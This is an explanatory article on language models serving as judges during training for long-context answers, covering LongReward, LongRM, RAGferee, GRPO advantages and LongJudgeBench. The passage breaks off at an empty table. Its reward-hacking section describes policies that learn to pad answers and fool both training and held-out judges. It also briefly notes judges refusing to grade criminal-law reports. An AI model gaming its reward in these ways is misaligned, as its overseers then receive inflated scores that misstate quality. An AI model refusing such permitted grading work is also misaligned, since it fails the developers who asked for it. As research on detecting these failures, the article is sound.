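# Language models as judges of long answers during training: correctness, logical consistency and factual accuracy

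## What does it mean for one language model to grade another during training?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then train it further to give answers that suit its users. This second stage requires a way to measure how good an answer is. An ordinary program can often grade arithmetic by comparing the final number with an answer key, or grade computer code by running tests. No such program exists for a literature review or an answer about a 300-page report, and experts who could grade these are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model as the grader.

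The model that grades is the *judge*. It receives the question, the answer and some instructions, and it returns a grade. The model being trained is the *policy*, and training adjusts it to increase a number called the *reward*. A *training judge* is a judge whose grades serve as the reward. A *held-out judge* is a different model, usually a stronger one, that developers use only to check results.

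In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model pick the better of two answers according to a short list of written principles, then trained their reward model on those choices instead of on human labels of harmfulness. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Both groups worked with chat replies, which are mostly short.

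### Two ways for an answer to be "long-context"

Models read and write in *tokens*, each of which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 4,000 tokens are about 2,600 English words. A model's *context length* is the number of tokens it can handle at once. Wu and colleagues report that context lengths have grown from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and to a million in some models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) also gives a figure of a million for the company's current models. At the same ratio, a million tokens is about 650,000 words, more than all of *War and Peace*.

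A *long-context response* is an answer to a long input, or an answer that is itself long. Two training sets that Wu and colleagues compare illustrate these cases. In LongAlign-10k, the average input is 12,134 words and the average answer is 169. In LongWriter-6k, the average input is 262 words and the average answer is 5,333. A judge of the first kind of answer has little to read in the answer itself, but must find the passage in a long document that confirms or refutes it. The second kind is hard to judge because of the answer's own length, since the ninth section may contradict the second. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that a judge of such answers has to assess overall organisation, consistency across sections, and coverage and depth over many subtopics. A research report that draws on a hundred papers poses both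 problems.

### What the grade is supposed to measure

Suppose a user supplies a 300-page history of a town and asks whether its old bridge stayed open for more than fifty years. According to the history, the bridge opened in 1890 and closed in 1950, and both dates are right. *Correctness* means that the answer reaches the right conclusion for the question asked, which here is "yes".

A correct answer can still fail on *logical consistency*, which requires that the steps follow from one another and that no part contradicts another. Suppose an answer states that the bridge opened in 1890 and that people were still crossing it in 1930, then concludes that it was open for more than fifty years. All three statements are true, but the two dates establish only forty years, so the conclusion does not follow from them. An answer that gave the closing date as 1950 on its first page and 1940 on its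 twelfth would contradict itself. A judge that checks only the final "yes" will give full marks despite either failure.

The other two criteria, *factual accuracy* and *faithfulness*, apply to individual *claims*, meaning statements that can be checked. Factual accuracy is truth about the world, and faithfulness is support from the supplied document. Suppose the answer adds that Scotland's Forth Bridge also opened in 1890. That claim is factually accurate but not faithful, because the town history never mentions the bridge. If the history misprinted the date as 1880 and the answer copied the misprint, the claim would be faithful but false.

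The choice between the last two criteria can change many of a judge's verdicts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the two as rules. The faithfulness rule flags an answer if the reference text fails to support any one of its claims. The factual rule flags it only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific statement that is false. A human annotator applied the factual rule to 900 short answers, and the researchers then had judges label the same answers under a prompt for each rule. On 300 answers written by the small model Llama-3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 under the faithfulness prompt and 20 under the factual one. Its agreement with the annotator, corrected for chance and with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.31 to 0.78. Two human annotators reached 0.81. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed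 much less, wrongly flagging 27 answers under the faithfulness prompt and 17 under the factual one, so the two models seem to have interpreted the same faithfulness prompt differently.

The right rule depends on the task. Someone reading a summary of a contract probably wants faithfulness. Faithfulness is the wrong rule for an open question, because a training judge with the faithfulness prompt would teach the policy to leave out true and useful things.

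Papers use the same terms differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, reserves "hallucination" for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and "factuality" for agreement with established knowledge, but many other papers don't distinguish the two. "Faithfulness" can mean that a document supports a claim, but according to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), some researchers use it to mean that a model's written reasoning reflects the process that actually produced the answer.

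### How a judge gives its verdict

In *pointwise* judging, the judge sees one answer and scores it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt that has the judge write a step-by-step analysis and then give one whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. In *pairwise* judging, the judge sees two answers and chooses the better one or declares a tie. In *listwise* judging, it ranks several answers.

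Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one, for judges as for people. Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss subtle differences and may drift if the judge model changes. But comparison takes more judge calls, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so eight answers make 28 pairs. Judges also tend to favour whichever answer comes first. On a deliberately hard test with very similar answers, GPT-4 in 2023 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. The standard remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped, which raises the total to 56 calls, while scoring each answer separately (pointwise judging) needs eight. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pointwise scores from 0 to 9 for most of its experiments to avoid these extra calls.

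Developers can give the judge help in any of these formats. One kind of help is a *reference answer*, which is a known good answer. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. It could solve some of those problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was grading misled it. Long open-ended tasks rarely have a single good answer to compare with, so developers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt, each of which the judge marks as met or unmet. In the experiments in *RankBuffer* (2026), a study of rewards for open-ended writing, a language model wrote three to five weighted criteria per prompt before training, and these stayed fixed. A rubric focuses the judge on specific criteria, but a policy can learn to satisfy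 them while the rest of the answer gets worse.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for the company's training software, gives a simple working example in which the judge decides whether a policy has needlessly refused a harmless request. The software inserts the request and the policy's answer into a prompt template, sends the result to the judge, and searches the reply for one of two fixed labels. The reward is 1 for "complied", 0 for "refused", and 0.5 if neither label appears. NVIDIA recommends using an ordinary program instead of a judge wherever exact matching or executable tests are enough, because it is faster, cheaper and more stable.

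Developers mostly use the verdicts in one of two training methods. One of these, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), works offline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which a model first writes pairs of answers to each prompt and human labellers mark the better answer in each pair. A judge can replace the labellers, as in LongReward, a method for answers about long documents. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. It pushes hardest on the pairs that the model being trained currently ranks the wrong way round. Because the judge finishes its work before training starts, its cost is predictable, but it never grades answers that show habits the model picks up during training.

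*Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, works online. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and *DeepSeek-V4* relies on it for training specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy, as it stands at that moment, writes a group of answers to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt; eight is now common.
2. The judge, or a reward model trained for the purpose, scores every answer.
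3. The software converts each score into an *advantage*, which says how far the answer stands above or below its own group.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, within limits on how far a single update can move the policy.

The online approach seems to help more as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simpler method, one that learned from the starting model's answers and one that learned from the policy's latest answers. They did about equally well early on, but the online version did clearly better later, when the policy had moved away from the starting model. However, the online approach requires the judge to grade every answer in every group throughout the run.

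In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a 9,000-token report contains one invented figure but still scores above its group's average, training reinforces the invented figure along with everything else.

### Which mistakes by the judge do harm

The formula for the advantage is short:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in the group spread. Suppose four answers to one prompt, A to D, deserve scores of 8, 7, 6 and 3. Their mean is 6, so they differ from it by 2, 1, 0 and −3. The squares of these differences average 3.5, and the square root of 3.5 is about 1.87. Dividing each difference by 1.87 gives the first column of advantages below. The other columns show the advantages when the judge scores every answer one point too high, and when it scores only D too high, by five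 points.

| Answer | Deserved score | Advantage | All scores +1 | Advantage | Only D +5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.07 | 9 | 1.07 | 8 | 0.90 |
| B | 7 | 0.53 | 8 | 0.53 | 7 | −0.30 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 | −1.51 |
| D | 3 | −1.60 | 4 | −1.60 | 8 | 0.90 |

The generous judge does no damage at all. Its extra point raises the mean by the same amount and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove a more general result for the objective behind DPO: a shift in reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. So a judge may even be lenient about law and harsh about medicine without misleading the policy, provided it treats all answers to the same question alike. (The scale has to have room. On a ten-point scale a judge that is three points too kind gives A and B a 10 each, and the difference between them vanishes.)

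If the judge overrates D, the worst answer gets as strong a push as the best. B, which the judge scored correctly, goes from encouraged to discouraged, and C takes the heaviest penalty in the group. If D got its extra points by accident, the damage is limited, because the next accident will favour some other sort of answer. But if D got them for being long and sounding confident, every group pushes the policy the same way, and it learns to write long, confident-sounding answers. Judges have had biases of this sort. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

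Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise when scores are close together, and *RankBuffer* reports that pointwise scores within a group often are. Suppose a judge gives four nearly identical answers 7, 7, 7 and 6, and the 6 is noise. The answer scored 6 gets an advantage of −1.73, a larger penalty than D received for being plainly bad. When all the scores are equal, the group provides no training signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains this for right-or-wrong rewards and calculates that, on a large set of mathematics problems, all the answers would receive the same reward in 44% of groups of eight.

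Implementations differ. *RankBuffer* divides by one less than the group size when it computes the standard deviation, which would shrink the values in the first column to 0.93, 0.46, 0 and −1.39. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it would give 2, 1, 0 and −3. All of these versions cancel a uniform shift in the scores, but not a bias towards one kind of answer.

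### Reward hacking, and what would count as improvement

*Reward hacking* is raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It requires no intention on the policy's part, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including padding if the judge rewards it. The usual symptom is a gap between two judges' scores. Liu and colleagues trained policies against small judges that scored answers without reasoning first, and tracked the results with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The training judges' scores kept rising, while the larger model's scores began to fall.

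A study without a held-out judge cannot reveal this gap. *RankBuffer* raised its policy's score from 31 to 83 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, but the same model supplied the reward and graded the test. Some of that gain may well be real, but the score alone doesn't show how much. A held-out judge is fallible too, since some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained also learned to fool the larger model.

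In this setting, training *improves alignment* when it makes the model serve the user's purpose more truthfully and reliably, whether or not the judge notices. A policy that learns to look up the bridge's closing date before answering has improved, even if a careless judge still gives it an 8. Learning to pad the same bad inference out to three confident pages is not an improvement, whatever score the judge gives.

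## How can a judge score an answer that draws on a very long document?

Language models tend to overlook material in the middle and towards the end of very long inputs, so a judge given the whole document along with the question and the answer may miss the relevant passage. If it does, it cannot tell a supported claim from an invented one. *LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving the judge several short readings instead of one long one. Other groups have since taken the opposite approach by training models specifically to grade answers to long inputs.

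### Four scores from short readings

LongReward grades an answer from 0 to 10 on each of four dimensions and uses the average as the reward. The judge can score two of them without the document. For *helpfulness*, it receives only the question, the answer and a few graded examples, and it writes an analysis before giving a score. The score depends on whether the answer is relevant, meets the user's needs and follows any formatting instructions. The judge can ignore truthfulness, which is scored separately.

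To score *logicality*, which corresponds to logical consistency, the judge looks for contradictions, bad inferences and arithmetic mistakes. It is instructed to use nothing outside the answer. In one published example, a model dated the start of the Russian occupation of Kherson to 24 February 2022 and, a sentence later, to 2 March, a contradiction that a judge can notice without reading the document.

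Scoring *faithfulness* takes three steps. First, the judge splits the answer into factual statements, roughly one per sentence, and replaces pronouns with names so that each statement makes sense alone. It leaves out introductory phrases and conclusions based on earlier parts of the answer. Next, a search program takes the document, cut into passages of 128 tokens (about 80 words), and finds the five that best match each statement. Finally, the judge compares each statement with its five passages and marks it as fully supported (1 point), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The faithfulness score is the average of these points multiplied by ten.

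Zhang and colleagues took the idea of splitting an answer and checking each part from FActScore, an earlier evaluation method that breaks answers into "atomic" facts much smaller than a sentence. They kept sentences whole because models often copy sentences from long documents, and a copied sentence is a good search query for its source. Keeping sentences whole also leaves fewer statements to check.

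*Completeness* measures whether the answer covers everything in the document that bears on the question. Searching the document for the answer's statements can't reveal what the answer left out, so here the judge reads the whole document in chunks of 4,096 tokens (about 2,700 words). A 64,000-token document makes 16 chunks. The judge extracts the relevant points from each chunk, then scores the answer against the collected points.

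Suppose the user with the 300-page town history asks what became of the old bridge, and the answer makes four statements. The history confirms that the bridge opened in 1890 and that it closed in 1950. It mentions the flood that later swept the bridge away but not the year that the answer gives. It contains nothing about the bridge's architect having designed the railway station. The faithfulness score is:

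10 × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 6.25

If the judge gives 8 for helpfulness, 9 for logicality and 6 for completeness, the reward is:

(8 + 9 + 6.25 + 6) ÷ 4 ≈ 7.3

This formula penalizes invention rather lightly. In an answer with 20 statements, replacing one supported statement with an invented one lowers faithfulness by 0.5 and the reward by 0.125. A one-point change in the much vaguer helpfulness score changes the reward by twice as much. Adding safe statements also offsets bad ones. Four more sentences copied from the history would raise the bridge answer's faithfulness score to about 8.1 and its reward to about 7.8, even with the claim about the railway station still in place.

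### What the short readings miss

Five passages, about 400 words in total, are enough to check "the bridge closed in 1950", which a single sentence in the history probably confirms or refutes, but not enough to check a statement about the whole document. The evidence that the council rejected repairs seven times may be spread over seven chapters, and no five passages can show that the history contains no mention of a toll. The search may also find a passage that supports a statement and miss a later one that corrects it.

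The judge's instructions allow a rating of full support only for statements "almost exactly the same" as something in the passages. An accurate paraphrase, or a sound inference from two passages, may therefore get half marks, while a copied sentence gets full marks. Training on these scores could lead a policy to quote more and infer less.

The completeness score has a similar gap, because a detail's relevance may depend on another chunk. Suppose the third chunk mentions that a councillor owned the ferry, and the twelfth that the same councillor blocked repairs to the bridge. Someone asking why the bridge closed would want to know both facts, but the third chunk alone gives a judge no reason to extract the one about the ferry.

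None of the four scores measures correctness directly. The splitting step drops the answer's conclusions. The logicality judge checks whether they follow from the rest of the answer, but neither it nor the helpfulness judge receives the document. Only the completeness judge could compare the conclusions with the evidence, but its instructions are about coverage. The method also doesn't test factual accuracy, so an answer that repeats a misprint from the document gets full marks unless something checks it against the web or another outside source.

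### Agreement with human preferences

Despite these gaps, LongReward's short readings worked better than giving the judge the full document. Zhang and colleagues rated answers by hand to create 464 pairs with a known human preference, then had several grading methods choose between the two answers in each pair. Their judge, Zhipu AI's GLM-4, agreed with the human preference 66.2% of the time with the short readings, and 57.1% of the time when it received the full document, both answers and the same four criteria. With the full document, it did no better than an ordinary reward model that saw only the question and the answer, which agreed 58.3% of the time.

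Faithfulness and completeness, the two scores that are based on the document, seem to provide most of the benefit. Leaving out either one reduced agreement to 57.8%. Leaving out helpfulness or logicality reduced it less, to 63.1% and 62.3% respectively, and those smaller drops could be due to chance, since the 464 pairs came from only 50 questions.

At 66.2% agreement, the method still ranks about one pair in three the wrong way round. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 65% is enough to guide training. Training on the best and worst of ten answers, as they do, may help, because these usually differ more than two answers picked at random. But the highest of ten scores is also more likely than most to be too high.

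### What training on the scores achieved

The policies were two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Zhipu AI's GLM-4-9B. Both had first learned from example answers, including GLM-4's answers to questions about 10,000 documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. For each of these questions, each policy wrote ten new answers and LongReward scored them, which took tens of model calls per answer. DPO then treated the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

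OpenAI's GPT-4o, the held-out judge, rated the models on 2,400 questions about long documents by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same models on preference pairs from two methods that require less computation. One used the ordinary reward model that ignores the document. The other always ranked an answer from the larger GLM-4 above the trained model's own.

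| Source of the preference pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Reward model that ignores the document | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| GLM-4's answer over the policy's own | 56.2 | 60.5 |
| LongReward | 59.9 | 62.1 |

LongReward scored highest for both models. For Llama, most of the gain seems to depend on grading answers against the document. For GLM, the reward model produced more than half of the gain (3.3 of 5.5 points) without access to the document. Almost any kind of preference training seems to have helped GLM.

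The trained models also included more facts in their answers, and GPT-4o may have favoured longer answers for their length. Zhang and colleagues did not correct for length on the long-document tests, but they did on AlpacaEval 2, the test of general instruction-following. Llama's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-turbo rose there from 12.4% to 14.2% and GLM's from 12.5% to 15.4%, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

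People also preferred the trained Llama model. Two of the authors compared its answers with the starting model's on 50 questions, without knowing which model had written which. The trained model won on 27 questions (54%), tied on 19 (38%) and lost on 4 (8%). The difference was clearest in faithfulness, where it won 32% of comparisons and lost 4%. In logicality, it won 14% and lost none. Chance would almost never produce such a large overall gap, but both graders had helped design the method and used its four criteria. The comparison therefore shows that training produced what the designers wanted, but it is less certain whether other readers would want the same.

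### More facts, and more unsupported ones

Zhang and colleagues also measured faithfulness separately, on 260 questions. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, split each answer into atomic facts and checked each one against retrieved passages. The share of supported facts rose for both models, which they present as a reduction in hallucination, but the number of facts per answer also rose by about half. Multiplying the average number of facts by the average share that were supported or unsupported gives a rough count of each kind per answer.

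| Model | Facts per answer | Share supported | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 21.8 | 91.9% | 20.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama, after | 32.9 | 92.9% | 30.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM, before | 18.4 | 91.4% | 16.8 | 1.6 |
| GLM, after | 28.1 | 93.6% | 26.3 | 1.8 |

So the trained Llama model's answers contain, on average, about ten more supported facts and about 0.5 more unsupported facts than before. Roughly 5% of the extra facts lack support, compared with 8% of the facts in its earlier answers. This tradeoff is probably good for someone who wants a thorough summary, but worse for a lawyer who would be content with the shorter answer and must retract any statement that turns out to be baseless.

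LongReward encourages the policy to move in this direction, because its completeness score rewards additional content and its faithfulness score depends on the proportion of unsupported statements, not their number. Much like the training reward, the GPT-4o-mini check splits the answer and searches for matching passages, so the two may well miss the same errors.

### Training a reward model to read long inputs

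LongReward uses a general-purpose model and works around that model's weakness on long inputs. The alternative is to train a dedicated reward model that doesn't have this weakness. Such a model can be *generative*, writing out a verdict as a prompted judge does, or *scalar* (also called discriminative), returning only a number. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of such models, Long-RewardBench, and a training recipe to improve them.

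Long-RewardBench has 1,900 items with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In 1,000 of them, the grader chooses between two answers, and in the other 900 it ranks two, three or four. The items cover question answering, summaries, citations, code, mathematics, safety and learning from examples in the prompt. Automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary, determine which answer is better, with no human preferences involved. Many of the worse answers come from a model whose task was made harder, for instance by removing part of the document or adding several thousand tokens of irrelevant text.

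In the first results, graders did much worse on longer documents. On questions about a single document of under 1,000 tokens, the best of four graders chose the right answer nearly every time. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored zero on the reasoning questions.

A grader that guessed would score about 50%, so confusion about the document cannot fully explain these figures. Tang and colleagues found that graders given long inputs often failed to follow the required reply format, and that some wrote an explanation that contradicted their own verdict. In a larger comparison, two graders scored higher on the longest inputs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.0% on inputs of about 8,000 tokens and 80.9% at 128,000, while Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, went from 57.1% to 80.8%. The longest items must have been easier in some other respect,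 so it is hard to tell from this benchmark how much accuracy a judge loses per thousand tokens.

The training recipe has two stages:

1. A strong model grades an answer with only the essential passages in front of it, where its verdict is most reliable. The researchers then put the irrelevant text back around those passages, and the grader in training learns to reproduce the verdict from the full-length input.
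2. Several strong models score each answer separately, and a vote identifies the verdict on which they most agree. Preference training, in a variant of DPO, then favours explanations that match that verdict over explanations that don't.

LongRM's first stage relies on the same observation as LongReward, that judges give better verdicts on short inputs. LongReward has to assemble the short input every time it grades an answer, whereas LongRM does so once, when preparing the training data. Training each model took at most 36 hours on eight graphics processors.

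Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved from 38.4% to 62.1% on pairs, averaged across lengths. That is slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro (61.1%) and below the much larger Qwen2.5-72B (65.5%), which had no such training. Much of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right format.

On the full benchmark, including the rankings, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 31.3 to 43.9. Tang and colleagues put chance at 37.5, which assumes that a ranking is right only if every position is right. But their appendix defines the ranking score as the share of positions that match. On average, a random ordering gets a third of the positions right with three answers and a quarter with four. By that definition, chance for the whole benchmark is about 43, and the trained grader is barely above it.

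Results from scalar models are another reason to doubt that the recipe is needed. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model of the same size, scored 50.1 before any of this training and 52.4 after it. A scalar model cannot get the reply format wrong, which may explain a good part of its lead.

Tang and colleagues also used a trained grader to train other models. A policy wrote two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, the grader picked one, and the policy learned to imitate the chosen answers. On LongBench, a general test of long-document tasks, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 34.97 to 35.90 and Qwen3-8B from 37.81 to 38.01. When the original version of the grader picked the answers instead, both policies got slightly worse. These results are encouraging, but Qwen3-8B's gain of 0.2 points is very small. Choosing between two answers also tests the grader much less severely than GRPO, which gives the policy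 thousands of chances to find the grader's mistakes.

### Training on pairs that only the evidence can settle

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) addressed a different weakness. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search step fetches text and the model answers from it. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the model should decline, but reward models trained on general preferences tend to rate an attempt above a refusal. One of them, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, rated the justified refusal higher in only 8% of such cases.

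The remedy is a small set of training pairs in which the better answer depends on the retrieved text. Coman and colleagues started from real search queries with known answers. For some, the passage with the answer was missing but related passages remained, so the question looked answerable but wasn't. A range of open models wrote answers, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer for relevance, support and whether it declined to answer. In each pair, the preferred answer is relevant and supported, while the rejected one is irrelevant or relies on information outside the retrieved text, even if that information is true. Where the text lacks the answer, a refusal is preferred to any attempt to answer. The final training set had 4,000 pairs, while those of the general reward models in the comparison had 20,000 to 2.4 million.

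On ContextualJudgeBench, a test of 2,000 answer pairs, the largest RAGferee model chose correctly 75.2% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the best general scalar model and 50% by chance. When Coman and colleagues left the retrieved text out of the training, the score fell to 56.9%, so the gain comes from learning to use the evidence, not just from new preferences. The model trained with the text recognised justified refusals 81.6% of the time, but it scored 65.3% on the completeness of summaries, below the 72.9% of a general model a third of its size.

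On a second benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, the order reversed. General reward models scored 67% to 74% and the RAGferee models 59% to 63%. Coman and colleagues make a reasonable case that the benchmark is at fault. When they deleted the retrieved text from every item, the general models lost only about four points, so most items hardly require it. The RAGferee models improved without the text, which suggests that it was distracting them. A grader that relies heavily on its evidence will do badly when that evidence is poor, as real search results often are.

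Coman and colleagues did not check DeepSeek-V3's labels against human judgement. They also did not use their models as a reward in training, which they left for later work.

### Developments in 2026

Judges have improved since these experiments. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges on 2,400 pairs with inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each pair compares two runs of a model that works through a long task piece by piece, keeping notes as it goes. The best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 74.75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones almost regardless of size. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 52.4%, while the older and much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 51.8%. Judges released since then are probably better.

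On the long-document reasoning tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 was right more than 90% of the time when the worse run had lost essential information, but no model exceeded 57% when the worse run had irrelevant material added to its notes. These were working notes, not finished answers, but a judge that misses irrelevant material would do little to stop a policy from learning to pad its answers.

General-purpose graders still do badly on ContextualJudgeBench. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that most open models and specialist reward models scored only slightly above chance. They strongly favored shorter answers, and responses that attempted an answer over those that declined. Training with DPO improved them, and a version of the small model Ministral-8B did best. That version's training data included pairs from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show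 how well it would grade unfamiliar material.

LongReward now influences other work mostly through its criteria. *LongCrafter* (2026) uses LongReward's four dimensions to compare the quality of training data, not as a reward. *LongFaith* (2025) reports that its training data gives better results than earlier datasets, including LongReward's, on most of its tests.

Developers of large models still check claims one by one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters, trained partly on questions about sets of 2 to 40 documents on one topic. One judge uses a reference answer as a guide to check that the answer addresses every part of the request. Another checks that the documents support every claim. Reflection AI found that judges become less reliable as the input gets longer, and it added a second kind of task that needs no judge.

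Those tasks start from a database. A program runs a query on it, such as which bridge built after 1880 stayed open longest, to get an answer that is certain to be right. The software then writes the relevant facts into documents, surrounds them with distracting material and asks the policy the same question. An ordinary program can check the reply, however long the documents are. *LongRLVR* (2026) also reduces the judge's role during training, with a checkable reward for the evidence the policy uses. Its 46,000 questions come with the supporting segments marked in advance, and a judge screens the questions and answers for quality before training begins.

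Both methods need questions with a known answer or known evidence, so they can't grade free-form summaries or analyses. After training on the judged tasks and the database tasks together, along with much else, Beam scored 67% on LongBench-v2, where human experts scored 50.1%. LongBench-v2 is a multiple-choice test, so the result is little evidence of whether Beam's long written answers became more faithful.

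## How often do judges agree with experts about long outputs?

Most of the experiments above used long documents and fairly short answers. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues tested eight judges on answers that run to thousands of words. On average the judges agreed with experts on 56.4% of decisions, compared with roughly half for guessing. The best combination of judge and instructions reached 67.4%. These figures vary a lot between tasks and depend on how the test counts agreement.

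### How researchers test a judge

Researchers ask experts to score or rank a set of answers, then have the judge grade the same answers. The simplest measure of agreement is *accuracy on pairs*, the share of pairs that the judge orders as the experts did. *Rank correlation*, commonly Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, compares whole orderings on a scale from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed).

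Suppose experts rank four reports A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Four reports make six pairs, and the judge gets every pair right except B and C, so its accuracy is 83%. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total:

(5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67

Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one, so a tau of 0.7 means that 85% of pairs are in the right order. This doesn't hold when there are ties. If the judge gives B and C the same score, its accuracy stays at 83% because it still hasn't picked the better report, but the version of tau that allows for ties rises to 0.91. A judge that uses only a few different scores can therefore have low accuracy but high rank correlation.

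Both measures concern *validity*, which is whether the verdict is right by the experts' standard. *Consistency* is whether the judge gives the same verdict when someone repeats the question or swaps the two answers, but a consistent judge can still be wrong every time. Some tests combine the two in *consistent accuracy*, which counts a pair only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that guesses would score 25%, so a consistent accuracy of 55% is well above chance.

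### Results on LongJudgeBench

LongJudgeBench, a test by Chen and colleagues, has 1,944 items, with outputs that average about 9,250 tokens, or 6,000 words. In the earlier tests of judges that they list, the average answer had at most 446 tokens. They tested seven models and ran one of them both with and without a reasoning step, which made eight judges. The models range from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and others from the first half of 2026. Each judge worked with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with reference material such as a known answer or an expert's report, and with both the rubric and the reference material.

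Of the 32 combinations, 12 scored above 60%. The best was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with reference material. The following accuracies are averages across the eight judges for each task.

| Task | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 research reports in Chinese | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| 640 research reports with tables and layout | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Scientific surveys: structure | 55% | 62% | 61% |
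| Scientific surveys: content | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – |
| Long reasoning: is the final answer right? | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| Medical reviews: which has more insight? | 52% | 48% | 50% |

Rubrics helped the judges a great deal on the Chinese reports, which experts had scored for coverage, insight, readability and instruction following, but made them worse at judging the content of surveys. About three quarters of the average gain from reference material came from the reasoning task, where the judge only has to compare a final answer with the correct one. The average gain on the other tasks was about two points. So reference material helps most where there is one right answer, which open-ended reports seldom have. Supplying both a rubric and a reference did slightly worse overall than supplying the reference alone.

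The experts also disagree with each other. Their agreement rate on the Chinese reports was 68.4%, so judges with a rubric may already agree with the experts about as often as another expert would. The experts' averaged scores are a steadier target than any single expert's opinion, but some of the remaining disagreement is surely not due to errors by the judges.

Newer or more capable models were not always better judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 46% agreement with experts when given a plain prompt, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B reached 55% without reasoning. GPT-5.2's rankings of survey content correlated negatively with the experts' in all four settings. Reasoning before the verdict lowered Qwen3-32B's average over the four settings from 57.6% to 52.5%, although it helped on the 640 reports.

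Few of the expert labels in LongJudgeBench concern factual accuracy, so a judge could score well on most of the benchmark and still overlook invented facts. For the 640 reports, annotators scored logical structure, presentation and bias, and did not try to verify every claim.

### Ties, refusals and prompts that don't fit

LongJudgeBench counts a judge's tie as an error if the experts had a preference. It also counts an error when a judge refuses to grade, which happened mainly with reports about criminal law, or when the prompt exceeds the judge's context length. Four surveys on one topic total about 115,000 tokens, not including a reference or rubric.

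A judge with an accuracy below 50% is therefore not necessarily worse than random guessing. On the 640 reports, with a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest accuracy of the eight judges (35%) but the highest Spearman correlation with the experts (0.35). It probably gave many reports the same score.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such ties matter. Its answers average about 3,000 tokens, and on most items the grader has to pick the best of four. General-purpose models graded the answers once by comparing them all side by side and once by scoring each one separately.

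| Judge | Choosing side by side | Scoring separately |
|---|---|---|
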